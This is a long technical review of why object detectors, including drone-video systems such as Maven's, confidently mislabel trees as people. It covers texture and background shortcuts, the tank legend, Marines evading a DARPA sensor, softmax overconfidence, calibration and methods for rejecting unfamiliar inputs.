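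A network can score well on ImageNet using small patches of texture, so it has little need to learn an object's outline. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one patch to another. It placed the correct class among its top five answers for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 percent for the ordinary network.

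They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 percent. Using a network trained on both original and repainted pictures as the basis of a Faster R-CNN detector raised the mAP on the Pascal VOC benchmark from 70.7 to 75.1. They attribute the gain to the preference for shape, but the network trained only on repainted pictures scored 70.6, no better than the original, so the gain may owe more to the variety of the training images.

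Later work has found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covered the whole picture with texture, including the background, while the shape filled only part of it. The textures also contained contours and pieces of silhouettes. Volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. The network trained on repainted pictures still based its decisions on small, texture-rich patches, so a high shape bias does not prove that a network uses the whole outline.

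Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. The table gives each viewer's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

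| Viewer | Outline disrupted (3 × 3) | Parts disrupted (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the parts were disrupted than when the texture was smoothed, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The selection of pictures may have influenced the numbers, because a ResNet-50 already classified most of them with high confidence. Still, the two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training, and one kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other under the finer shuffle. CLIP came close to the human results in every column.

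When a detector marks a tree as a person, local shape could explain the error at least as well as texture could. A trunk has two parallel vertical edges, and a small crown makes a rounded top. A network that adds up such parts without checking how they fit together may need nothing more to report a person. A person in drone video may be too small for the difference between local and overall shape to matter. The pictures in this experiment were 224 pixels wide and each piece of the finer grid was about 37 pixels wide, so the person in the earlier example, 19 pixels tall and 5 wide, would fit inside one piece.

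Overhead images may encourage other shortcuts. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of aerial and satellite images and found that it relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs or medical images. Removing colour also noticeably reduced its performance. Many of the classes were kinds of land, such as fields or residential areas, which are themselves patterns, so the result may not apply to a detector trained to find people. Still, it suggests that the reliance on shape seen in everyday photographs may not apply to such a detector either.

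### Background in place of the object

The soil in the invented example is a background cue. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much such cues contribute. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and trained networks only on the backgrounds, with the object blacked out or covered. These networks classified about 40 to 50 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

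They also pasted each object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class, such as a dog on the lawn from a different dog picture, or of a random class. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 82.3 percent with same-class backgrounds and 76.3 percent with random-class backgrounds. The misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for the ImageNet-trained networks and by 13 to 22 for networks trained on the nine classes alone.

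The comparison between the two pasted conditions matters because cutting and pasting itself lowered accuracy. The same ResNet-50 scored 96.2 percent on the untouched pictures and about 14 points lower when the object was pasted onto another background of the same class. That drop was more than twice the further drop caused by a misleading background. A study that compared only original pictures with pasted ones would have attributed both drops to the background.

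For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network report the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, and the results for single backgrounds are more relevant here because a drone crew doesn't meet backgrounds chosen to defeat its software. One scene taken from an insect picture made a network classify 52 percent of the non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds had much less effect. If people-detectors behave similarly, a few kinds of terrain could account for many of the false detections of people.

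When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures of objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. Background is often a useful clue, so a network that ignores it gets some pictures wrong that it would otherwise get right. They also found that more accurate networks tended to be less affected by changes in background, which gave some reason to expect the problem to shrink over time.

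Image classifiers still rely on the background to identify objects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers (a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly) and versions of CLIP. The test images were 1,137 scenes with the original object removed and another pasted in, ranked by how much the new object's class differed from the original's. Every model became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest matches to the most distant. When the scenes were left empty, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3 percent of the time, although they had 1,000 classes to choose from.

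Natural scenes caused most of the interference. Scenes shaped by people more often had the reverse effect, with accuracy rising as the mismatch grew. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this. If they are right, a drone's detector would face more interference from the background over open country than over built-up areas.

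They also examined one transformer, ViT-B/16, and found errors in which many image patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong. A simple procedure that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although they measured this on the same images they had used to develop it.

CLIP belongs to this group despite its near-human result in the shuffling test. Training on captions seems to make a model less dependent on local shape without ending its dependence on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) likewise treats misleading backgrounds as a continuing source of error in CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns against relying on accuracy alone, since a model may fail on a changed picture because it confuses two similar classes rather than because it relied on the background. Comparing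 matched and mismatched backgrounds answers only part of this objection.

Larger models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report objects that are not in the image, partly because those objects often appeared against similar backgrounds in training, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Reporting an absent object is closer than mislabelling a dog to drawing a "person" box where there is nobody. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers a benchmark for such errors and starts from the premise that more varied training data has not eliminated them.

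### What happens in a detector

Most of these experiments used classifiers, which must give one label for a whole picture. A detector can report no object, and it scores one box at a time, which should limit the influence of the background. But Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found that the background still had considerable influence. They pasted objects from some photographs into others and moved them in small steps. An elephant pasted into a living room went undetected in many positions and was labeled a chair in another. In some positions it also made the detector miss a cup or some books elsewhere in the room, or relabel a chair as a couch.

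Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an object into 29 pictures at different positions. In about 21 percent of positions, it changed at least one of the detector's other results. They counted two boxes as the same if they shared a class and had an IoU of at least 0.5. Much of the effect occurred because the pasted object covered something, and the figure was 4.5 percent where it covered none of the original objects. Pasting also leaves sharp, unnatural edges, which may confuse a detector in ways that a real object would not.

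In the researchers' most useful result for Maven, a YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When they blanked everything outside the box, the label remained "zebra". When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". The class score depended on the animal, on the other pixels in the box and on pixels outside it. A rectangular box around a person always includes some ground, and the network's features also draw on pixels outside the box. Yellow soil can therefore raise a "person" score without any fault in the software, because the training boxes contained it too.

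A larger study partly contradicts the idea that context creates false people. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed everyday objects against new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to YOLO26. Missed detections rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33 to 61 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, because the detector had often produced no suitable candidate box. On unmodified photographs, the detectors also missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical settings than in moderately typical ones.

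So a strange background mostly makes detectors miss objects, but this doesn't settle why they mistake trees for people. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds without detectable objects, so that they could trace every box to the object they had pasted in. That probably removed many of the scenes in which a detector would have mistaken a tree for a person. Their test also changed the scene around a real object, whereas with a lone tree on yellow soil, the background is familiar and the object only resembles the target. The shortcut hypothesis depends on both the resemblance and the background, and nobody seems to have tested the two together with people seen from drones.

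Retraining helps somewhat. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 altered pictures to YOLO's training set, some with new backgrounds and others with rotated, resized or moved objects. Missed detections on ordinary pictures fell by 9 to 21 percent, but the total number of boxes rose by 22 to 36 percent. The extra boxes could outweigh the benefit for an analyst who already complains that the software marks everything.

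### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of a much older story about shortcuts, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. The network did perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but then failed on new ones. Someone eventually noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all the ones without tanks on sunny days.

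The tank story is probably untrue. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for its source, and his *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, the earliest in print from around 1992. They disagree on almost every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, whether they were photographed on sunny or cloudy days, and what the network picked up instead of the tanks, such as shadows or differences in how the film was developed. None leads back to a report, a laboratory or a named researcher who saw it happen.

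Branwen traces the story to a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen guesses that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early project report described a step that removed overall brightness from the images. If this was the system Fredkin heard about, its designers had already dealt with his objection, but because the final reports were classified, nobody could correct the rumour.

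One version in the collection closely resembles the Maven case. A Reddit user wrote in 2015 that the Army had tested image-recognising missile seekers in northern Germany in the 1980s, with excellent results, but later found that they were responding to trees with small tank-like features. According to the post, the seekers scored other vehicles in the same forests just as high and did not detect tanks alone in the desert. The post is anonymous and has no source, so it is no better as evidence than the other versions.

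Branwen accepts that networks pick up accidental patterns in their training data, but he thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. Developers now vary the brightness and colour of training images on purpose, and large collections come from so many photographers and places that few accidental patterns hold throughout. He cites a 2011 experiment in which the accuracy of a car recogniser trained on ImageNet fell from 57 to 36 percent on another collection, a serious loss but far from the total failure in the legend.

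These arguments are convincing when the supposed shortcut is the weather. A detector could hardly rely on overall brightness, because it has to draw a box around the tank, and the brightness of the whole picture doesn't show where the tank is. The arguments are weaker against the shortcut suggested for Maven's trees. A network can use a dark upright shape both to place the box and to label it, and the shape is still there when the brightness changes. Footage from a few drones over one region also lacks the variety that Branwen's argument depends on. Even a detector pretrained on ImageNet would have learned mostly from that footage what people look like from above. Wildlife cameras moved to new locations have shown that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

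### Marines who did not look like people

A detector that has learned "upright walking shape" in place of "person" should also miss people who don't have that shape. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes such a case in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to touch the robot that carried the sensor without being detected.

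All eight people evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Scharre attributes the result to distribution shift, because the system had learned from people walking and missed people who somersaulted or hid.

WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) both retell the story of the test, but it comes from a single source, DARPA official Phil Root, who told it to Scharre. It is also unclear how reliably the system detected Marines who walked normally on the seventh day. If it missed some of them too, the tricks may have mattered less than they seem to in the story.

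The somersaulting pair are the clearest case of a shortcut, because their bodies were in plain view and any human guard would have recognised them. The box and the fir tree hid most of the body, so even a detector with a perfect grasp of the human form might have reported nothing. A guard would still have been suspicious of laughter coming from a box, but that requires knowing what is normal for a box, which is separate from recognising the human form.

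Six days of one squad walking is a very narrow training distribution, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test was no guide to what AI could do in 2023. Newer detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar poses. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated one object in a picture and left the rest unchanged, their five detectors missed it about 94 percent more often on average, while false positives rose by only 6 percent. They used everyday objects and rotated them flat, like turning a photograph, so the figures can't be applied directly to a somersaulting Marine.

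## How a tree gets a confident "person" label

A detector that has learned to recognize "dark upright shape" instead of "person" will give a lone tree a high raw score for "person". It may still not draw a box around the tree, because nearly every detector can also output "none of these". But the detector can fail to choose that output when its training images contained nothing like the tree, and the way it computes scores can then give a weak resemblance a confidence score near 100%.

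### How detectors represent "none of these"

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by how they handle everything outside their target classes. Early designs such as OverFeat used a softmax that made the scores for the target classes add up to 1, so they assigned every patch of an image to one of those classes. Engineers could discard patches with a low top score, but Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that such a softmax still cannot return "none". These designs produced many false positives and have fallen out of use.

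In Faster R-CNN and many other detectors, "background" is one of the softmax classes. Dhamija and colleagues note that even on real targets, the background score is higher than the score of the correct class, so these detectors compare each target score with the threshold separately instead of reporting the class with the highest score. With a threshold of 0.3, a box that scores 0.55 for "background" and 0.40 for "person" appears on the screen as a person.

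RetinaNet, a one-pass detector from 2017, has no background class. It computes each class score separately with the sigmoid function:

score of class *k* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z_k*))

These scores need not add up to 1. The network represents "none of these" by giving every class a low score. Raw scores of −3, −4 and −5, for example, become 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Early YOLO versions also compute an "objectness" score, meant as the probability that a box contains any of the target classes. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many objects outside those classes, so it is more like a measure of whether the box contains any object at all. A lone tree on bare ground might well get a high objectness score.

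All of these designs learn what to reject from the background in their training images. Candidate boxes that barely overlap any hand-drawn box serve as examples of "none of these". *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) calls such examples "known unknowns" and things absent from training "unknown unknowns". An acacia seen from above is a known unknown only if the training footage contained something like it. A network may still reject an unfamiliar tree because it resembles familiar background, but nothing in training ensures this. Dhamija and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject unfamiliar objects reliably, since it has a few target classes and the world contains an unlimited number of others.

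They illustrate the problem with detectors that had learned the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, which include cows and horses but not elephants. On pictures of objects outside the 20 classes, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. In another example, a detector reported a train with a score of 0.86 where there was only background. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't indicate how often such errors happen, but they show that the errors can occur with both softmax and separate sigmoid scores.

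### A higher score without new evidence

Suppose a network with three classes gives a tree a raw score of 4 for "person", 2 for "background" and 1 for "vehicle". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the softmax score for "person" is 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84. The table compares this with two other sets of raw scores.

| Raw scores for person, background, vehicle | "Person" | "Background" | "Vehicle" |
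|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| −1, −3, −4 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

In the second row every raw score has doubled. The order of the classes and the ratios between their raw scores are the same, and there is no new evidence of a person, but the person score rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Training encourages this inflation. If the patch did contain a person, the loss would be 0.17 at a score of 0.84 and only 0.02 at 0.98. A network can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging its raw scores on examples it already classifies correctly.

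Each raw score in the third row is 5 lower than in the first, but the softmax scores are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. "Person" can therefore score 0.84 while fitting poorly, as long as the listed alternatives fit much worse. Sigmoid scores avoid this problem, since a low raw score always gives a low sigmoid score, but they also inflate when raw scores are scaled up. Doubling a raw score from 1.7 to 3.4 raises the sigmoid score from 0.85 to 0.97.

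*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of network can give confidence scores arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs far from its training data. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores are linear functions of the pixel values. As all the pixel values are multiplied by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax score of one class approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting image, including random noise.

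Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. To test how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues took networks trained on four collections of small images, multiplied random noise until the networks were 99.9 percent confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting images still got confidence above 95 percent.

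A tree in drone video is much closer to the training images than noise is, so tests on ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things are more relevant. One network of the same kind was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average top score was 0.95 on CIFAR-10's own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. The scores fell on unfamiliar pictures, but an average of 0.76 would still pass most thresholds.

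### Ordinary photographs that fool detectors

Two public test sets collect confident errors by detectors on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) built the first by running EfficientDet-D7, then one of the most accurate detectors, on about 1.9 million photographs from the OpenImages collection. The detector had learned COCO's 80 classes. In 43,860 images, at least one of its boxes scored above 0.8 but matched either no hand-drawn box or one of a different class. Five people then checked each image for faulty reference labels and for objects that were blurred or partly hidden, which left 7,934 images.

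In these images, for example, the detector labelled a shark as an airplane and a moth as an umbrella. COCO has no fish class and therefore few underwater photographs, so the network had little chance to learn to treat sharks as background. Lau and colleagues tested seven detectors on the new set. The last column of the table does not count boxes on objects outside COCO's classes as false positives.

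| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, without penalty for objects outside COCO's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

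EfficientDet-D7 lost 74.5 percent of its mAP and Faster R-CNN lost 36.3 percent. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer, more accurate detectors are no more robust. But they chose only images that EfficientDet-D7 had already got wrong, which weakens this conclusion. That probably explains why it scored below the smaller D4, which it beats on COCO. Still, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 each lost about 70 percent of their mAP although their errors played no part in the selection, so several designs must share many of the mistakes. Faster R-CNN is an exception. Without the penalty for objects outside its classes, it did slightly better than on COCO, so those objects could account for its entire loss.

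Because of this selection, these numbers also don't measure how common such errors are. The final set contains about 0.4 percent of the photographs that EfficientDet-D7 processed, and it leaves out every picture that another detector misclassified but this one did not.

In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet to build the second test set, which measures only false positives. They first removed the ImageNet categories that overlap with COCO's classes, leaving about 600. Then they ran a more recent detector, Co-DETR, on 50 pictures from each category and dropped the categories that produced few or no boxes. They kept pictures from the remaining categories if a box scored above 0.3, and removed by hand any that contained an object from COCO's classes. They limited each category to the 100 pictures with the highest scores. When Co-DETR mistook several categories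 for the same class, they kept only the worst. For example, it mistook koalas, sea lions and dugongs for bears, so they kept only the dugongs.

This left 3,772 pictures in 50 categories, on which a perfect detector would draw no boxes. COCO-FP combines them with COCO's usual 5,000 validation images. All 26 conventional detectors in the comparison scored lower on the combined set. The table shows mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for six of them, including those with the smallest and largest drops.

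| Detector | COCO | COCO-FP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

These drops can't be compared with the larger ones on Natural Adversarial Objects, because COCO-FP keeps all the ordinary images and adds pictures without targets, so recall stays the same and only precision can fall. A false box lowers mAP only if it scores higher than some correct ones. Most of YOLOv9-E's loss came from false boxes that would pass a score threshold of 0.3. When Liu and colleagues left those boxes out, its mAP averaged over all overlap limits rose from 50.2 to 54.5, close to the 55.6 it had reached on COCO.

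Co-DETR, which selected the pictures, had about an average drop, so the errors are not peculiar to it. But the selection may still make detectors that make different mistakes look better than they are. Faster R-CNN's small drop could mean that it produces few false positives, or only that dugongs don't fool it. *DASH* (2025), a test set for models that answer questions about pictures, partly addresses this problem. It collected errors from three models and kept only the pictures that also fooled two others. This removes errors peculiar to any one model, but the result is still a collection of failures, not a sample of ordinary pictures.

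Neither detector test set contains drone video. Most COCO-FP pictures show one large object against a simple background, so confident false positives also occur when an object covers many pixels.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving detectors the names of the confusing objects. Some newer detectors take their classes as text, so an engineer can add "tree" to the list without retraining. With the 50 extra names, YOLO-World-X's mAP on COCO-FP rose only from 57.4 to 58.1, and Grounding DINO-B's fell from 71.0 to 66.9. Liu and colleagues warn that a known software problem may have affected the second result. Even so, adding "tree" might not have stopped a detector from marking trees as people.

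### Calibration and the Air Force test

A score of 0.9 suggests that nine out of ten such detections are correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of detections that prove correct. To measure it, testers sort the detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its precision:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of detections in the group × |precision − average score|)

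For example, the hypothetical frame described earlier has ten boxes, four on people and six on trees. Four boxes scored above 0.75. Their average score was 0.885, and three of the four were on people, a precision of 0.75, so the gap is 0.135. The other six averaged 0.633, but only one was on a person, so the gap is 0.467. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the boxes gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 0.135 + 0.6 × 0.467, or about 0.33.

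A low calibration error does not make a detector useful. If the software gave all ten boxes a score of 0.40, the error would be zero because four in ten are correct, but the scores would no longer help an analyst tell likely people from likely trees. Calibration error also leaves out missed detections, because they have no score.

The best-known military example of poor calibration is a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In the first set of data, the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. In the second, a different sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set, but estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent.

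If both figures refer to the same detections, the gap is 65 percentage points. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. Simpson gave the figures from memory or in round numbers, and did not define "right". Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson mentioned only a second set of sensor data, not field use.

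He blamed the training data and said the result was "not the algorithm's fault". The training data probably does explain the low accuracy, since a network that has only learned missiles from the side has little basis for recognising them from above. It is a less convincing explanation for the high confidence, because softmax and sigmoid scores can be high on unfamiliar input whatever the training data, as the arithmetic above shows. Training on images from the new angle would probably have fixed this failure, but another unfamiliar angle could cause a new one.

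### Adding hard negatives

The most direct remedy is to run the detector on footage without people, collect the false "person" boxes, label them as background and train the network again. These examples, called hard negatives, are easy to label because a labeller only has to confirm that a scene contains no people, and most drone footage presumably shows empty ground. But if the labeller overlooks people under trees, the network learns to reject them.

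Goswami (2020), in *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection*, tested a cruder version. He trained Faster R-CNN on 21 classes from OpenImages, once with only the 77,429 images that contained at least one of those classes and once with those plus another 79,112 that contained none. The additional images, which he had not picked for being confusing, raised precision for 19 of the 21 classes. For "person", precision rose from 9.6 to 14.6 percent and recall fell from 73.9 to 71.2 percent. Per 100 real people, false boxes fell from about 700 to about 416, and the detector missed about three more people.

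This is a single experiment by one author, and the labels were incomplete, so some of the "false" boxes were probably on real people. The very low precision also suggests that he counted boxes with very low scores. His other result shows the risk of using too high a proportion of negative images. When he continued training on negative images alone, recall for "person" dropped to 45 percent after 100 steps and 1 percent after 300. Goswami attributes this to the incomplete labels, but a simpler explanation is that a network trained without any targets can minimise its loss by labelling everything as background.

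Hard negatives work only for the kinds of objects a team has found. Images of trees from one Afghan valley would probably help in the next valley but might not in a mangrove swamp. This is the main argument for methods that try to recognise unfamiliar input in general.

### Rescaling scores and rejecting unfamiliar boxes

Temperature scaling is the method that takes the least work. It divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the raw scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the "person" score drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The team does not need to retrain the network. It tests the network on labelled images not used in training and picks the *T* that makes the scores best match how often the network is correct.

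Hein and colleagues accept that temperature scaling improves calibration on images like those used in training, but it does little for unfamiliar ones. It never changes which class has the highest score. In a detector with only "person" and "background", it also leaves the ranking of the boxes unchanged, so a tree that scored higher than a man still does. If the Air Force program chose between two options, temperature scaling could not have lowered its confidence to match its accuracy. A higher temperature pushes the two scores towards equality, but the higher one never falls below 0.5, and the program was right only 25% of the time. A team that chose *T* on oblique images would also have had no reason to choose a high value.

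The energy score aims to restore some of the information that softmax throws away. In its simplest form, with the sign reversed so that a high value means familiar, it is:

familiarity = ln(sum of exp(*z_k*) over all classes *k*)

The energy score gives a familiarity of 4.17 for the raw scores 4, 2 and 1, and −0.83 for −1, −3 and −4, although softmax gives "person" 0.84 in both cases. The software can reject the second box because no label fits it well. This also needs no retraining, only a cut-off, which researchers usually set so that 95 percent of detections on familiar images pass. If correct detections passed at that rate, a detector that found 80 percent of people would then find about 76 percent. The inflation described earlier weakens the energy score. Doubling the first set of raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the familiarity to 8.02, so a tree with inflated scores looks more familiar.

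Other methods ignore the final scores and compare the network's features with those of known objects. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, argue against using a detector's last layers for this, because those layers serve only to separate the target classes and may discard whatever distinguishes an unknown object. Their method, PLUM, takes features from an earlier layer and measures how far each box lies from the average of the nearest known class. It then ranks that distance only among boxes of similar size, with separate groups for boxes that touch the edge of the image. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. PLUM gave that box a score of 0.002 and a real horse 0.92.

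Researchers usually report such results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50 percent. PLUM reached 91.5 and 94.5 percent with Pascal VOC as the known data, and 95.1 and 97.5 percent with BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. These are the highest figures in its comparison for methods that use no outside model.

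Grouping boxes by size could matter for drone images, in which people look small. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which a single cut-off for all boxes catches none of the large unknown objects, and separate cut-offs for small and large boxes raise the AUROC from 71 to 92 percent. If the software rejects boxes ranked in the lowest 5 percent of their group, it is guaranteed to reject at most 5 percent of real targets in that group, but only if those targets resemble the ones in the reference data. People in a new kind of terrain may not, so the method could reject many of them.

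### Training on artificial outliers

A team can also train the network to give low scores to artificial images. In Hein and colleagues' version, half of each training batch was ordinary images and half was smoothed noise, for which the network had to spread its scores evenly over all classes. A stronger variant, ACET, first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. ACET needs no new photographs, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, going from 8.9 to 8.4 percent. The table shows its effect on unfamiliar pictures. "Accepted" is the share of these that pass a cut-off set to let through 95 percent of familiar pictures.

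| Unfamiliar pictures | Average top score, ordinary training | Average top score, ACET | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 | 78% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other classes | 0.76 | 0.76 | 72% | 71% |

The training worked very well on house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but had almost no effect on CIFAR-100. A tree that resembles a man is more like the CIFAR-100 case. To cover such cases, Dhamija, Günther and Boult, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained the network to be uncertain about negatives, which were real images of other classes. They report significantly better rejection, but their tests used small pictures such as handwritten digits, and the method again requires someone to collect suitable negatives.

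Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) is the best-known version for detectors. It generates artificial features just outside the clusters that the known classes form, and trains Faster R-CNN to distinguish them from the known classes' features by their energy scores. Ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer, with an mAP of 48.9 on Pascal VOC compared with 48.7 for the standard version. The benefit is less certain, because Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

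### Why good rejection scores can mislead

VOS also set the standard benchmark for this task, which uses Pascal VOC or BDD100K as the known data and selected images from COCO and OpenImages as the unknown data. Any box that a detector draws on the unknown images counts as an error, on the assumption that those images contain no objects of the known classes.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that this assumption is false. The "unknown" images include people, parts of people and dining tables, which belong to Pascal VOC's classes, and a method loses points for correctly accepting such a person as known. Detectors also drew no box on many of the images. With BDD100K as the known data, Faster R-CNN drew no box on 59 percent of the OpenImages images, so the published AUROC figures cover only the remaining 41 percent. The VOS-trained version drew boxes on slightly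 more, 46 percent.

They removed the overlapping images and grouped the rest by how closely they resembled the known data. Then they tested several detectors with a range of rejection methods, including the energy score, and measured the share of unknown objects that each combination found and labelled as unknown. This share was about 14 percent on the most similar images. On the least similar, it was about 3 percent for methods based on the detector's output and about 9 percent for methods based on its features. AUROC had shown no clear difference between the groups.

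These low numbers are a bigger problem for a self-driving car than for Maven. A car that ignores an unknown object on the road, such as a camel, is dangerous, whereas a person detector should draw no box on a tree. *Open-set object detection* (2024) makes a related distinction between methods that only reclassify the boxes a detector has already drawn and methods that also try to locate unknown objects. For Maven's operators, the more important result is that Montoya and colleagues found detectors more likely to mistake an unknown object for a known one when the two were similar.

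A deeper problem is that the known and unknown images in the standard benchmark come from different collections. Lee and colleagues warn that a method can do well by recognising the style of the photographs instead of the objects in them. They propose testing methods on boxes that contain no object. A sound method should have an AUROC of 50 percent on these boxes, because only the source of the picture distinguishes them.

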